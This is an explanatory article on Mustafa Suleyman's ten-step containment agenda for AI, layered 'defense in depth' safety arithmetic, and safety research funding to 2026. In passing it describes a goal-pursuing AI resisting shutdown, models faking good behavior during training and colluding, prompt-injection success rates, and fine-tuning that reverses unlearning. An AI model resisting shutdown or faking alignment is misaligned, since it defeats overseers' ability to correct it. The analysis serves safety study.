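# The 2023 Containment Agenda for Advanced AI and Its Record to the End of 2026

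## The 2023 containment agenda and its authors

The containment agenda is a program of ten measures for keeping powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), under the control of the societies that use them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published it in September 2023 as the last chapter of *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. The measures begin with safety research inside laboratories and end with treaties and mass movements. Suleyman mainly argues that no single measure would be enough, but that all ten together might be. He continued to argue for the agenda in interviews and articles until early 2024, while governments were starting to negotiate with AI companies about safety.

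### The authors

Suleyman left Oxford University without a degree to help start the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counseling service, and later worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman ran its applied AI work, took a policy post at Google in 2019 and left in 2022 to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed him for its podcast in the week the book came out, and that conversation is the fullest record of his views at the time.

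Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars and released Pi, a chatbot for conversation and emotional support. It was also training frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Training them takes a lot of compute, or computing power, which developers measure in arithmetic operations or chips. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was running 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would have 22,000 by December. He was therefore proposing limits on an industry in which he was a serious competitor. In March 2024 he moved to Microsoft to lead its consumer AI division, Microsoft AI. Landymore (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that he was still its chief executive in November 2026.

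Bhaskar is a British writer who co-founded the publishing company Canelo and was writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019. Suleyman narrates the book in the first person, and reviewers have generally treated its proposals as his.

### The argument of the book

Suleyman and Bhaskar use "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around a general-purpose invention, such as steam power. The coming wave is based on AI and on synthetic biology, which is the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. They start from the premise that useful technology spreads by default, because demand drives prices down and lower prices bring in more users. Suleyman (2024) gives two examples in *Containment for AI*. Gutenberg had the only printing press of its kind in Europe in the 1440s, and fifty years later the continent had about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold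 69 cars eight years after inventing his first, and a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines.

Examples of inventions that spread cannot prove that every invention must spread. Suleyman answers the best-known exception, nuclear weapons, by pointing to the thousands of warheads still in place and the long record of accidents and close calls. Suleyman and Bhaskar also acknowledge some success for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, and for the bans on biological and chemical weapons. In their view, all of these efforts concerned narrow technologies, and none halted a general-purpose one. In *AI's Wave*, a review for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) thought professional historians would still find the wave metaphor simplistic.

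Spread matters because inventors lose control over what other people do with their inventions. *From the Page* (Rowe 2025) excerpts a chapter in which Suleyman recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping blind people, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. With AI and synthetic biology, the surprises could be far worse. Suleyman describes a seminar at which a professor warned that, with cheap machines that print DNA, one person could probably already kill a billion people. He doesn't name the professor or test the figure in the opening chapter, so the story is better evidence of why he is alarmed than of how great the danger is.

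A government frightened by such prospects might put everyone under constant surveillance, which Suleyman regards as equally bad. He argues that giving up new technology would not work either, because societies that stop innovating lose the ability to solve their problems and tend to collapse. He calls this the dilemma, in which openness leads toward catastrophe and the control needed to prevent it leads toward oppression. Containment is meant to open a "narrow path" between the two.

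Four features, in Suleyman's account, make this wave harder to contain than earlier ones:

- Asymmetry: a small group or a single fault can have effects out of all proportion to its size. Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave*, a review, picks out his example of one system controlling the autonomous vehicles of a whole territory.
- Hyper-evolution: developers test, copy and improve the technology at great speed, and he expects the pace of software to carry over into biology and manufacturing.
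- Omni-use: the same technology serves almost any purpose. The older term "dual-use" covers only a civilian and a military application.
- Autonomy: systems act without constant human supervision, sometimes in ways their makers cannot predict.

These features matter for policy because they weaken the usual regulatory tools. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they have little to count when a small team works on rented computers. Legislators need years to pass a law, while developers release new models within weeks. A ban on one application leaves the underlying technology available for others. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that all technology is to some extent asymmetric and omni-use, and they single out autonomy as the real novelty. They argue that development continues regardless because of rivalry between states, profit, a research culture built on publishing, and the ego of scientists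 and founders.

All this supports the title of the first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible." Chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible," and the ten steps follow in chapter 14. Nothing in between refutes the opening claim. Suleyman still writes in the later chapters that containment is "not possible in our current world," so the steps are a plan for changing that world. A reader can accept the need expressed by "must" and still doubt the plan.

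Suleyman also uses "containment" very broadly, for a society's ability to monitor a technology, restrict it and if necessary shut it down. In the 2024 essay he distinguishes this from the Cold War policy of the American diplomat George Kennan, who wanted to confine Soviet power, and from the practice of sealing a dangerous system in a box. He wants people to remain able, in the extreme case, to say no. Elsewhere he speaks more mildly of guardrails. Guardrails require much less than the ability to shut a technology down, so it is hard to judge whether containment has succeeded. A reviewer on the online forum LessWrong, in *Book review*, had to guess the term's meaning from the advice that came with it.

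### The ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar present the steps in this order:

1. Technical safety: governments and companies pay for far more research on making AI and biology safe, on the scale of the Apollo program, with a dependable off switch as the hardest goal.
2. Audits: people outside the development team verify that systems are as safe as their makers claim.
3. Choke points: governments use scarce inputs, above all advanced chips, to slow development and buy time for regulation and defenses.
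4. Makers: critics of the technology help to build it, and developers design controls into it from the start.
5. Businesses: founders adopt company structures that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Governments: states build technology themselves, license the developers of the most sophisticated systems and shift taxes from labor toward capital.
7. Alliances: countries, including adversaries, agree on common rules and create international bodies to check on AI.
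8. Culture: developers report their failures promptly so that others can learn from them, and researchers pause to consider consequences before they build or publish.
9. Movements: citizens put pressure on everyone responsible for the other steps.
10. Coherence: the people carrying out the nine other steps make them reinforce one another.

Suleyman and Bhaskar ask readers to picture the steps as concentric circles. The engineers and biologists who can change a system directly are at the center. Audits add outside inspectors, the business step adds founders and shareholders, and the government step adds officials and taxpayers. Treaties require the consent of several states, and movements depend on the public. In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, the two authors call the whole "an overarching lock" that joins engineering, ethical values, regulation and international collaboration.

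The steps fit the picture of rings only loosely. Choke points come third, close to the center, but the chapter's main example is a government measure, the US export controls of October 7, 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. Coherence is a condition on all the other steps and has no ring of its own.

### The July 2023 commitments

Six weeks before the book appeared, Suleyman's company, Inflection, had accepted a modest version of some of these ideas. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), counted eight rules and described them as non-binding. President Biden told the companies they had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's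 *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

The companies promised to have their systems' security tested before release, both by their own staff and by outsiders. A common method is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system fail or misbehave. The companies also agreed to share information about managing risks, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) records, and to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists further promises of a process for watermarking AI-generated sound and images, and of public reports on each system's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses.

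The signatories also promised to treat model weights as core intellectual property. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behavior, so anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the developer's permission. Meta signed this promise while it was publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so in practice the promise covered theft but not deliberate release.

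The administration presented the commitments as a first move. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation with both parties. Suleyman wanted some of the promises to become law. When 80,000 Hours asked him what should be mandatory, he named disclosure of the size of each developer's latest model, a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching in bioweapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering. He also told Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, that he saw no "real harm at this stage," but would rather governments acted too early than too late.

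### What Suleyman expected, and when

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, and misalignment is a system's pursuit of something its developers did not intend. In 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that misuse was the near-term problem, since models could help people with bad intentions do serious harm at scale. He saw no evidence that models were about to run out of control by themselves, and kept to "a decade timeframe" for that risk, by which he meant the medium term, too distant to predict closely. He still gave a nontrivial probability to some kind of existential threat within the decade.

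He would revise the estimate if AI systems could set their own goals and act without oversight (autonomy), or rewrite their own code and retrain themselves (recursive self-improvement). He said that Inflection worked on neither capability and was not trying to build a superintelligence.

Suleyman emphasized misuse partly for tactical reasons. He said that years of talk about superintelligence had put policymakers off, whereas national security officials listened when he spoke of hostile groups and threats to the state. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on misalignment at the end, Suleyman called it "a super critical issue" and said he wanted ten times as many people working on it.

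Suleyman expected raw capability to advance much sooner. In the book he expected AI to match people on a very wide range of tasks within three years. He also thought it plausible that within two years a model could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business with minor human help. Wiblin rightly saw a tension here, because a system that can design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and arrange delivery already has much of the autonomy that Suleyman placed a decade away. Suleyman replied that a person would still register the company and manage the bank account. That is reassuring only while developers choose to keep people in those roles, and Wiblin noted that many were already trying to reduce human oversight.

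Suleyman has since shortened his own timeline, and by June 2026 he was saying that superintelligence was near (Llopart, 2026, *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca*). That September he warned that the way Anthropic trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

### Self-interest and realism

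Suleyman's business interests left him open to criticism, especially over open models, whose weights anyone can download. He did not object to the open models of 2023, and thought that the release of Meta's Llama 2 had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe. He worried about models a hundred to ten thousand times larger, which might give individuals the power of organizations or even states. He goes further in a passage of the book quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, accepting that containment will involve "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders."

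Developers of open models objected that Suleyman, with a billion dollars of investment, was telling everyone else not to share. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours he could see that he appeared to be reinforcing his own success. He called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest" but said he still believed he was right. His argument could be sound even if he profited from it, and Wiblin, who ran no AI company, agreed with him. But Suleyman acknowledged the conflict only for open models, and licensing could protect established companies in much the same way. He recommended licensing to Axios that same week, with the strict licensing of aircraft as his model.

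Wiblin also asked whether Inflection was speeding up the race that Suleyman wanted to slow. Suleyman mainly answered that the danger lay in the proliferation of power, so a larger training run was not in itself a threat, and that the incentives to build were so strong that his abstaining would change nothing. He added that taking part had given him a seat at the White House. The argument from incentives is weak support for a program of restraint, because every frontier developer can make it, and if all of them do, none has a reason to stop. It also implies that any slowing has to come from outside the companies. This was roughly Suleyman's position, since he said that most of the threats in the book were for the state to address.

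Mitcham and Fuchs doubted that states could achieve containment. They credited Suleyman with a sincere attempt but found "something deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the proposals, including the Apollo program for safety. They also asked whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. Suleyman admits that no functional "we" exists to carry out such a plan, and proposes to build one. The reviewers viewed the steps on government and alliances more favorably, since lawmakers in Europe and the United States were already moving toward regulation. But they wondered whether Suleyman had fallen into what he calls pessimism aversion, the tendency to look away from dark prospects.

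The LessWrong reviewer made the opposite criticism, judging the advice "likely too ordinary" for the size of the problem. On this view, the steps might all be feasible and still fall short. The reviewer's strongest complaint is that Suleyman gives only one sentence of the book to avoiding autonomy and recursive self-improvement, the two capabilities he told 80,000 Hours could bring the ten-year danger forward.

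## How layered protection works and how it fails

The case for the ten steps depends on their combination, and in his 2024 essay Suleyman wants the measures to be "interlinked and mutually reinforcing." Engineers call this approach defense in depth, which means protecting people with several imperfect measures instead of one perfect one. They know from decades of experience that it often fails when a single event disables several layers at once. The agenda has that weakness, and many of its steps are also useless unless other steps work first.

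### Origins in nuclear safety

The term "defense in depth" comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publication *Defense in Depth*, by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the term from there to nuclear reactors. The people responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, feared an explosive release of radiation and set up several "lines of defense." These included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, trained operators, spare cooling and power systems, and a last-ditch shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase seems to have entered the nuclear industry at Hanford in 1958. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors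 in a 1965 letter to Congress.

The Commission had already stated the idea in 1957, when it wrote that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two more lines of defense also failed (quoted in NRC, 2016). *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people had not always used or defined the term "defense in depth" consistently.

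*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels of protection, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. The first level prevents faults through cautious design and good construction, and the second uses control systems to catch the faults that occur anyway. At the third level, dedicated safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for, and at the fourth, further procedures limit severe accidents that go beyond those plans. At the fifth, emergency services outside the plant protect the public from any radiation that escapes. Prevention has priority because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left normal conditions. The group called the independence of the levels a key element, since a failure at one level must not spread to the next.

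### The Swiss cheese model and its arithmetic

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, pictured each protection as a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Accident investigators in aviation and medicine use the model widely. A pilot's mistake rarely causes a crash, because the copilot, a cockpit warning or an air traffic controller usually catches it.

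If the barriers fail independently, the share of threats that gets past all of them is the product of their individual miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this formula as the whole claim behind layering, and complains that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds. If five independent barriers each miss 20% of threats, the share that gets through is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000.

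If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause disables all five barriers, the share that gets through rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00032), or about 5%, more than 150 times as much. Extra barriers of the same kind hardly help, because the shared cause disables them too. Halving every barrier's miss rate also leaves the total at about 5%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause cuts it to about 2.5%.

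Engineers call it common-cause failure when one event disables several layers of protection at once. An IAEA advisory group warned in 1996 that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and also disable the means of dealing with it. This happened in 2011 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies. According to NEI Magazine, the engineered systems held up remarkably well far beyond the conditions they were built for. The weakness was in crude rules for layering, such as designing against the failure of one component at a time. In *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the advisory group still considered layered protection valid but wanted the levels to be more independent. It pointed out that small reactors on one site may share a control room and so fail together.

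The percentages in these calculations are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for the agenda. Nuclear engineers can at least try to measure them for reactors. For newer plants, the advisory group assumed less than one case of severe core damage per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and warned that much smaller figures would be hard to validate. Frontier developers' safety policies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

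### Delay, detect, defend

Suleyman and Bhaskar also draw on a plan for preventing engineered pandemics by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic single-handedly. His response has three parts:

- Delay: governments keep dangerous knowledge and materials out of reach. They agree to ban experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, require insurance against catastrophe and make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Esvelt estimated that universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.
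- Detect: laboratories sequence all the genetic material in samples such as airport wastewater, so that a spreading virus shows up even if nobody was looking for it. He put the cost at a couple of billion dollars a year.
- Defend: essential workers receive protective equipment, at less than $300 per person, and buildings install lamps whose ultraviolet light kills airborne viruses. Esvelt acknowledged that nobody had yet tested how far the lamps would reduce transmission between people.

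Delay is a temporary protection in this scheme. Esvelt wants it to last until reliable ways of containing a virus exist throughout the world. The agenda's choke points also protect only temporarily, and their value depends on what other people build in the meantime. Detection has a similar limit, since an early alarm does little good if power workers and nurses have no protective equipment.

Esvelt also told 80,000 Hours that "nature is not trying to kill us," meaning that natural outbreaks do not seek out weak spots as a deliberate attacker does. A barrier that stops 80% of random threats may therefore stop far fewer of those designed to get past it.

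### Barriers, links and the tenth step

*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the layers guarding a nuclear site against intruders are not independent. Each layer detects or delays an intruder, but neither detection nor delay helps unless a response follows, so the whole system fails if any one layer does.

Many of the agenda's steps work as a chain, in which every link must hold. An audit protects people only if the auditors get access to the model, have enough time before release and know what to look for, and if an official then understands their findings and has the power to delay the release. If each of these five links holds with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest, the chain holds with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A sixth link would lower that to 26%. For the five-link chain to hold nine times in ten, each link would have to be about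 98% reliable. Five independent barriers, any one of which could stop a threat, would together stop more than 99.9% of threats if each worked 80% of the time, and a sixth would improve that result further.

Backing up each link makes the whole chain much more reliable. Nuclear security does this by applying defense in depth separately to detection, delay and response. In the audit chain, two agencies might each have the legal right to inspect a model, and two officials might each have the power to stop its release. If every link could work in either of two independent ways, each 80% reliable, a link would hold 96% of the time and the whole chain about 82% of the time.

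This is why coherence is a separate step. Suleyman and Bhaskar warn against "a gap-filled cacophony of competing programs." Someone has to make sure the auditors' findings reach an official who can use them in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, likewise concludes that separate safeguards become a safety architecture only when designers specify how they connect, including which alarm triggers which override and how quickly.

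The same work also calls for safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all. Coherence can reduce that independence. If one ministry funds the research, appoints the auditors, issues the licenses and negotiates the treaties, its programs should fit together well, but one new minister could undo them all.

If five links each hold 80% of the time, the chain works 33% of the time when they fail independently and 80% of the time when they always fail together. If five barriers each stop 80% of threats, 0.032% get through when the barriers fail independently and 20% when they always fail together. The agenda therefore needs close coordination along each chain and independence between its barriers. Suleyman and Bhaskar emphasize coordination much more.

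### Shared causes of failure in the agenda

Commercial competition weakens every step that relies on developers' restraint. A competing company has reasons to spend less on safety research, give auditors less time, hide its failures from rivals and loosen any corporate structure that slows it down. Its safety-minded engineers work under the same pressure. The technical safety, audits, makers, businesses and culture steps therefore all share this cause of failure.

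Rivalry between states mainly threatens alliances and licensing, because a government that fears falling behind will hesitate to limit its own companies. It affects choke points differently, since rivalry with China gave the United States a motive for its chip controls. But those controls probably make China less likely to agree to a treaty.

Officials in Washington control export rules, public research money, treaty signatures, and any federal licenses or rights of access for auditors. One election can therefore weaken all five steps at once, and the American political turn of 2025 was a common cause of this kind. Movements are less exposed because citizens in a democracy can organize without permission from a company or ministry. But a movement cannot inspect a model or switch it off, so it depends on companies and officials to do so under pressure.

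### Whether AI safety methods fail independently

The same question arises inside the innermost ring, technical safety. The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai examine it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), starting from a calculation like the one above. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case out of ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, the combined risk stays at 10%, ten times the risk of relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

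They then checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.

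Dung and Mai judged that these three techniques share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if a model learns early to fake good behavior, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. They could also fail as capabilities grow, because human raters could no longer judge a system far beyond their own skills, and a sudden jump between generations could leave the AI rater or the weaker supervisor too far behind. Combining them would therefore add much less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses.

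Other combinations looked better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, and has different weak points. Together the two cover every condition on the list except dangerous generalization, where a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, avoided that problem. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid it because it would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future, so commercial competition also limits which layers are used.

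This argument is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They ran no experiment to test whether the techniques fail on the same cases. Their summary table also contradicts their text in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems to solve, as free of deception and collusion, but the text says both could occur. The finding about the three low-overhead techniques is stronger, because they depend on the same training process and on the same assumption that people or models can judge answers well.

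Developers have adopted layering all the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers. Training makes a model less likely to cause harm, filters block dangerous requests and outputs, and monitoring after release helps to trace misuse. The fourth layer is society's ability to resist and recover from harm. Some useful barriers lie outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. Layering works better against accidents and misuse than against broad social effects such as job losses, which have no single path that a barrier could block.

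The evidence on the inner layers is mixed. Developers' figures for models released up to July 2025 show slowly improving resistance to prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around safeguards. Skilled attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, the safeguards stopped about 93% of single attempts, so a defense that stops most single attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

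Releasing a model's weights removes two layers of protection at once, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Training offers limited backup. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning," which suppresses dangerous knowledge in a finished model. Removing harmful material from the data before training seems to be more durable.

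### Complacency

Layers may also make people careless. An engineer who knows that auditors will check a model may test it less thoroughly, while the auditors may assume that the engineer has already tested it properly, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

Carelessness would have to be extreme to make five independent layers worse than one careful layer. If each layer's miss rate rose from 20% to 50%, about 3% of threats would get through all five, roughly 100 times as many as before but still far fewer than the 20% that get past a single careful layer. The five would do worse only if each missed more than about 72% of threats. But complacency tends to spread through an organization or an industry, so it can weaken several layers at once. The calculation then no longer applies, because it assumes that the layers fail independently.

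The IAEA group's rule for nuclear plants is that having several elements of defense does not justify continuing to operate without one of them, and that all of them should normally be available while a plant is producing power. The people responsible for each layer therefore have to treat it as if it were the last. A nuclear regulator can enforce the rule by keeping a plant shut. The agenda's nearest equivalent is licensing, and without it a developer can keep training and releasing models while the audits or failure reports are missing.

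## An Apollo program for safety research

The first step in Suleyman and Bhaskar's agenda is technical safety. They counted 300 to 400 AI safety researchers at the leading laboratories in 2022, about 1% of the 30,000 to 40,000 AI researchers in all. They called for "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety" (quoted by Mitcham and Fuchs in *Issues in Science and Technology*) and thought that hundreds of thousands of people should be working on it. About 400,000 people worked on the original Apollo program at its height.

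The proposal has four parts:

- Governments and companies pay for far more safety research.
- A law obliges frontier developers to spend a fixed share of their research and development budgets on safety. The book suggests at least 20%, and wants developers to report important findings to a government working group.
- Developers test advanced systems rigorously before releasing them.
- Engineers find a dependable way to switch off any system that threatens to run out of control.

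Switching off an advanced AI system is harder than it sounds. An operator can cut the power to a data center, but that achieves little if copies of the model are running elsewhere, and it may do great harm if hospitals and banks depend on it. A system that pursues a goal may also resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

### What the comparison implies

Apollo cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the equivalent today at $100 billion. That is slightly low, since 0.4% of an economy of about $30 trillion is $120 billion, but it is close enough for a rough comparison.

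The best public figures for safety spending cover philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each large funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The eight amounts for 2025 add up to $566 million, and the 13 expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion.

Both totals are rough, partly because some funders pass money to others on the list, so a few grants count twice. The 2026 figure also includes $250 million from an OpenAI Foundation program that also covers biological defense and the effects of AI on young people. By November 1 the foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of the program's grants.

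Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI and data centers in 2025, according to Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* (2025). $320 billion is about 565 times $0.566 billion.

| Spending in one year | Amount | Multiple of 2025 safety philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety philanthropy, 2025 | $0.57 billion | 1 |
| Safety philanthropy, 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion | 3.3 |
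| Apollo, as a share of today's US economy | $100 billion | 177 |
| AI spending planned by four companies, 2025 | $320 billion | 565 |

The ratio of 565 to 1 overstates the gap. Much of the $320 billion went to data centers that serve customers, and the philanthropic total leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, whose budgets the companies generally do not publish. If those teams had spent ten times as much as all the philanthropists together, total safety spending in 2025 would have been about $6.2 billion, and the four companies would still have planned to spend about 51 times as much on AI.

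Headcounts are also hard to find. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field since 2022, estimated that in 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and related work. The field has grown, but the book called for a workforce at least a hundred times larger.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, two months before the book came out, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, something close to the book's minimum share.

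Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that its total allowance never came close to the promised 20%. One of them said the company had not settled what the promise meant. According to Quartz's account, it could have been 20% in each of four years or 5% a year.

The wording mattered because the pledge covered a fixed quantity of compute. If a company quadruples its compute in a year, a quantity that was 20% of the total at the start is only 5% at the end. If the company also spreads that quantity evenly over four years, the team's allowance in the second year is little more than 1% of what the company then has. OpenAI could therefore have met the literal terms of its pledge while giving safety a rapidly shrinking share of its compute.

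Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." By August, at least eight more safety researchers had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, so the episode hurt OpenAI more than the field.

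### A legal minimum

Superalignment is the best argument for putting the share into law. OpenAI chose the number itself, announced it publicly and had well-known scientists in charge of the work, but nobody could make the company provide the compute it had promised.

Others besides Suleyman wanted a fixed share. In October 2023 a group that included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and a Nobel laureate asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. But Suleyman did not press the idea consistently, and he left it out of the mandatory rules he proposed to 80,000 Hours in the week of publication.

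No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a minimum for safety spending by December 2026. Lawmakers regulated procedures instead. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The policies set thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy but sets no minimum spending. The nearest thing to a budget rule is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to give the staff responsible for severe risks adequate money and computing power, though the code doesn't specify an amount.

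A minimum share would be easy to evade. A developer could claim that making its chatbot more reliable is safety research, even though it would have done that work for its customers anyway. Regulators would have to define safety research, decide whether computing power counts toward the budget, and inspect the accounts. Even a partly evaded rule could increase safety funding substantially. Under a 20% rule, a developer with a research budget of $10 billion would have to spend $2 billion on safety. If half of that were relabeled product work, the remaining $1 billion would exceed everything philanthropists gave to safety research in 2025.

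### Public money

Governments have funded safety research in small amounts. Britain has funded it most deliberately, through the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff. In 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. In the government's announcement, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

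The fund pools public, corporate and charitable money. In February 2026, the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some come with computing power that universities could not otherwise afford. Ministers also promised a second round for that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This falls short of an Apollo program, which needs commitments that last for years.

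Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a more unusual program, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Researchers first build a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system will act, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. The system must then supply a proof that its actions keep the risk of those outcomes below a set limit, and simpler software checks the proof. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the underlying mathematics, on verification and on how such systems would fit into society. The approach could give much stronger assurance than testing, but the proof applies to the real grid only if the model is accurate.

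In October 2026 the British government announced a larger package, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Another £165 million went to biosecurity, the half of Suleyman and Bhaskar's Apollo program that people discussing AI tend to overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute no cash, but will provide up to £200 million in computing, model access and technical help for a new biosecurity laboratory.

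In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a $20 million program on safe learning systems, funded partly by Open Philanthropy. Its successor, AI Forge, is more closely tied to defense. NSF launched it in June 2026 with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. AI Forge pays universities to study interpretability (what happens inside a model), control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) and robustness (withstanding attack). The program carries out a promise in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as DARPA (2026) notes.

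DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the spending on the grounds that industry neglects problems with no immediate commercial use. That is a good reason for public funding, and close to Suleyman's own. But the scale is modest, with awards in the current cycle worth about $1.5 million over one year. A month after the launch, the government pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

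### Philanthropy and the commitments of 2026

Most of the growth has come from one foundation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The foundation gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

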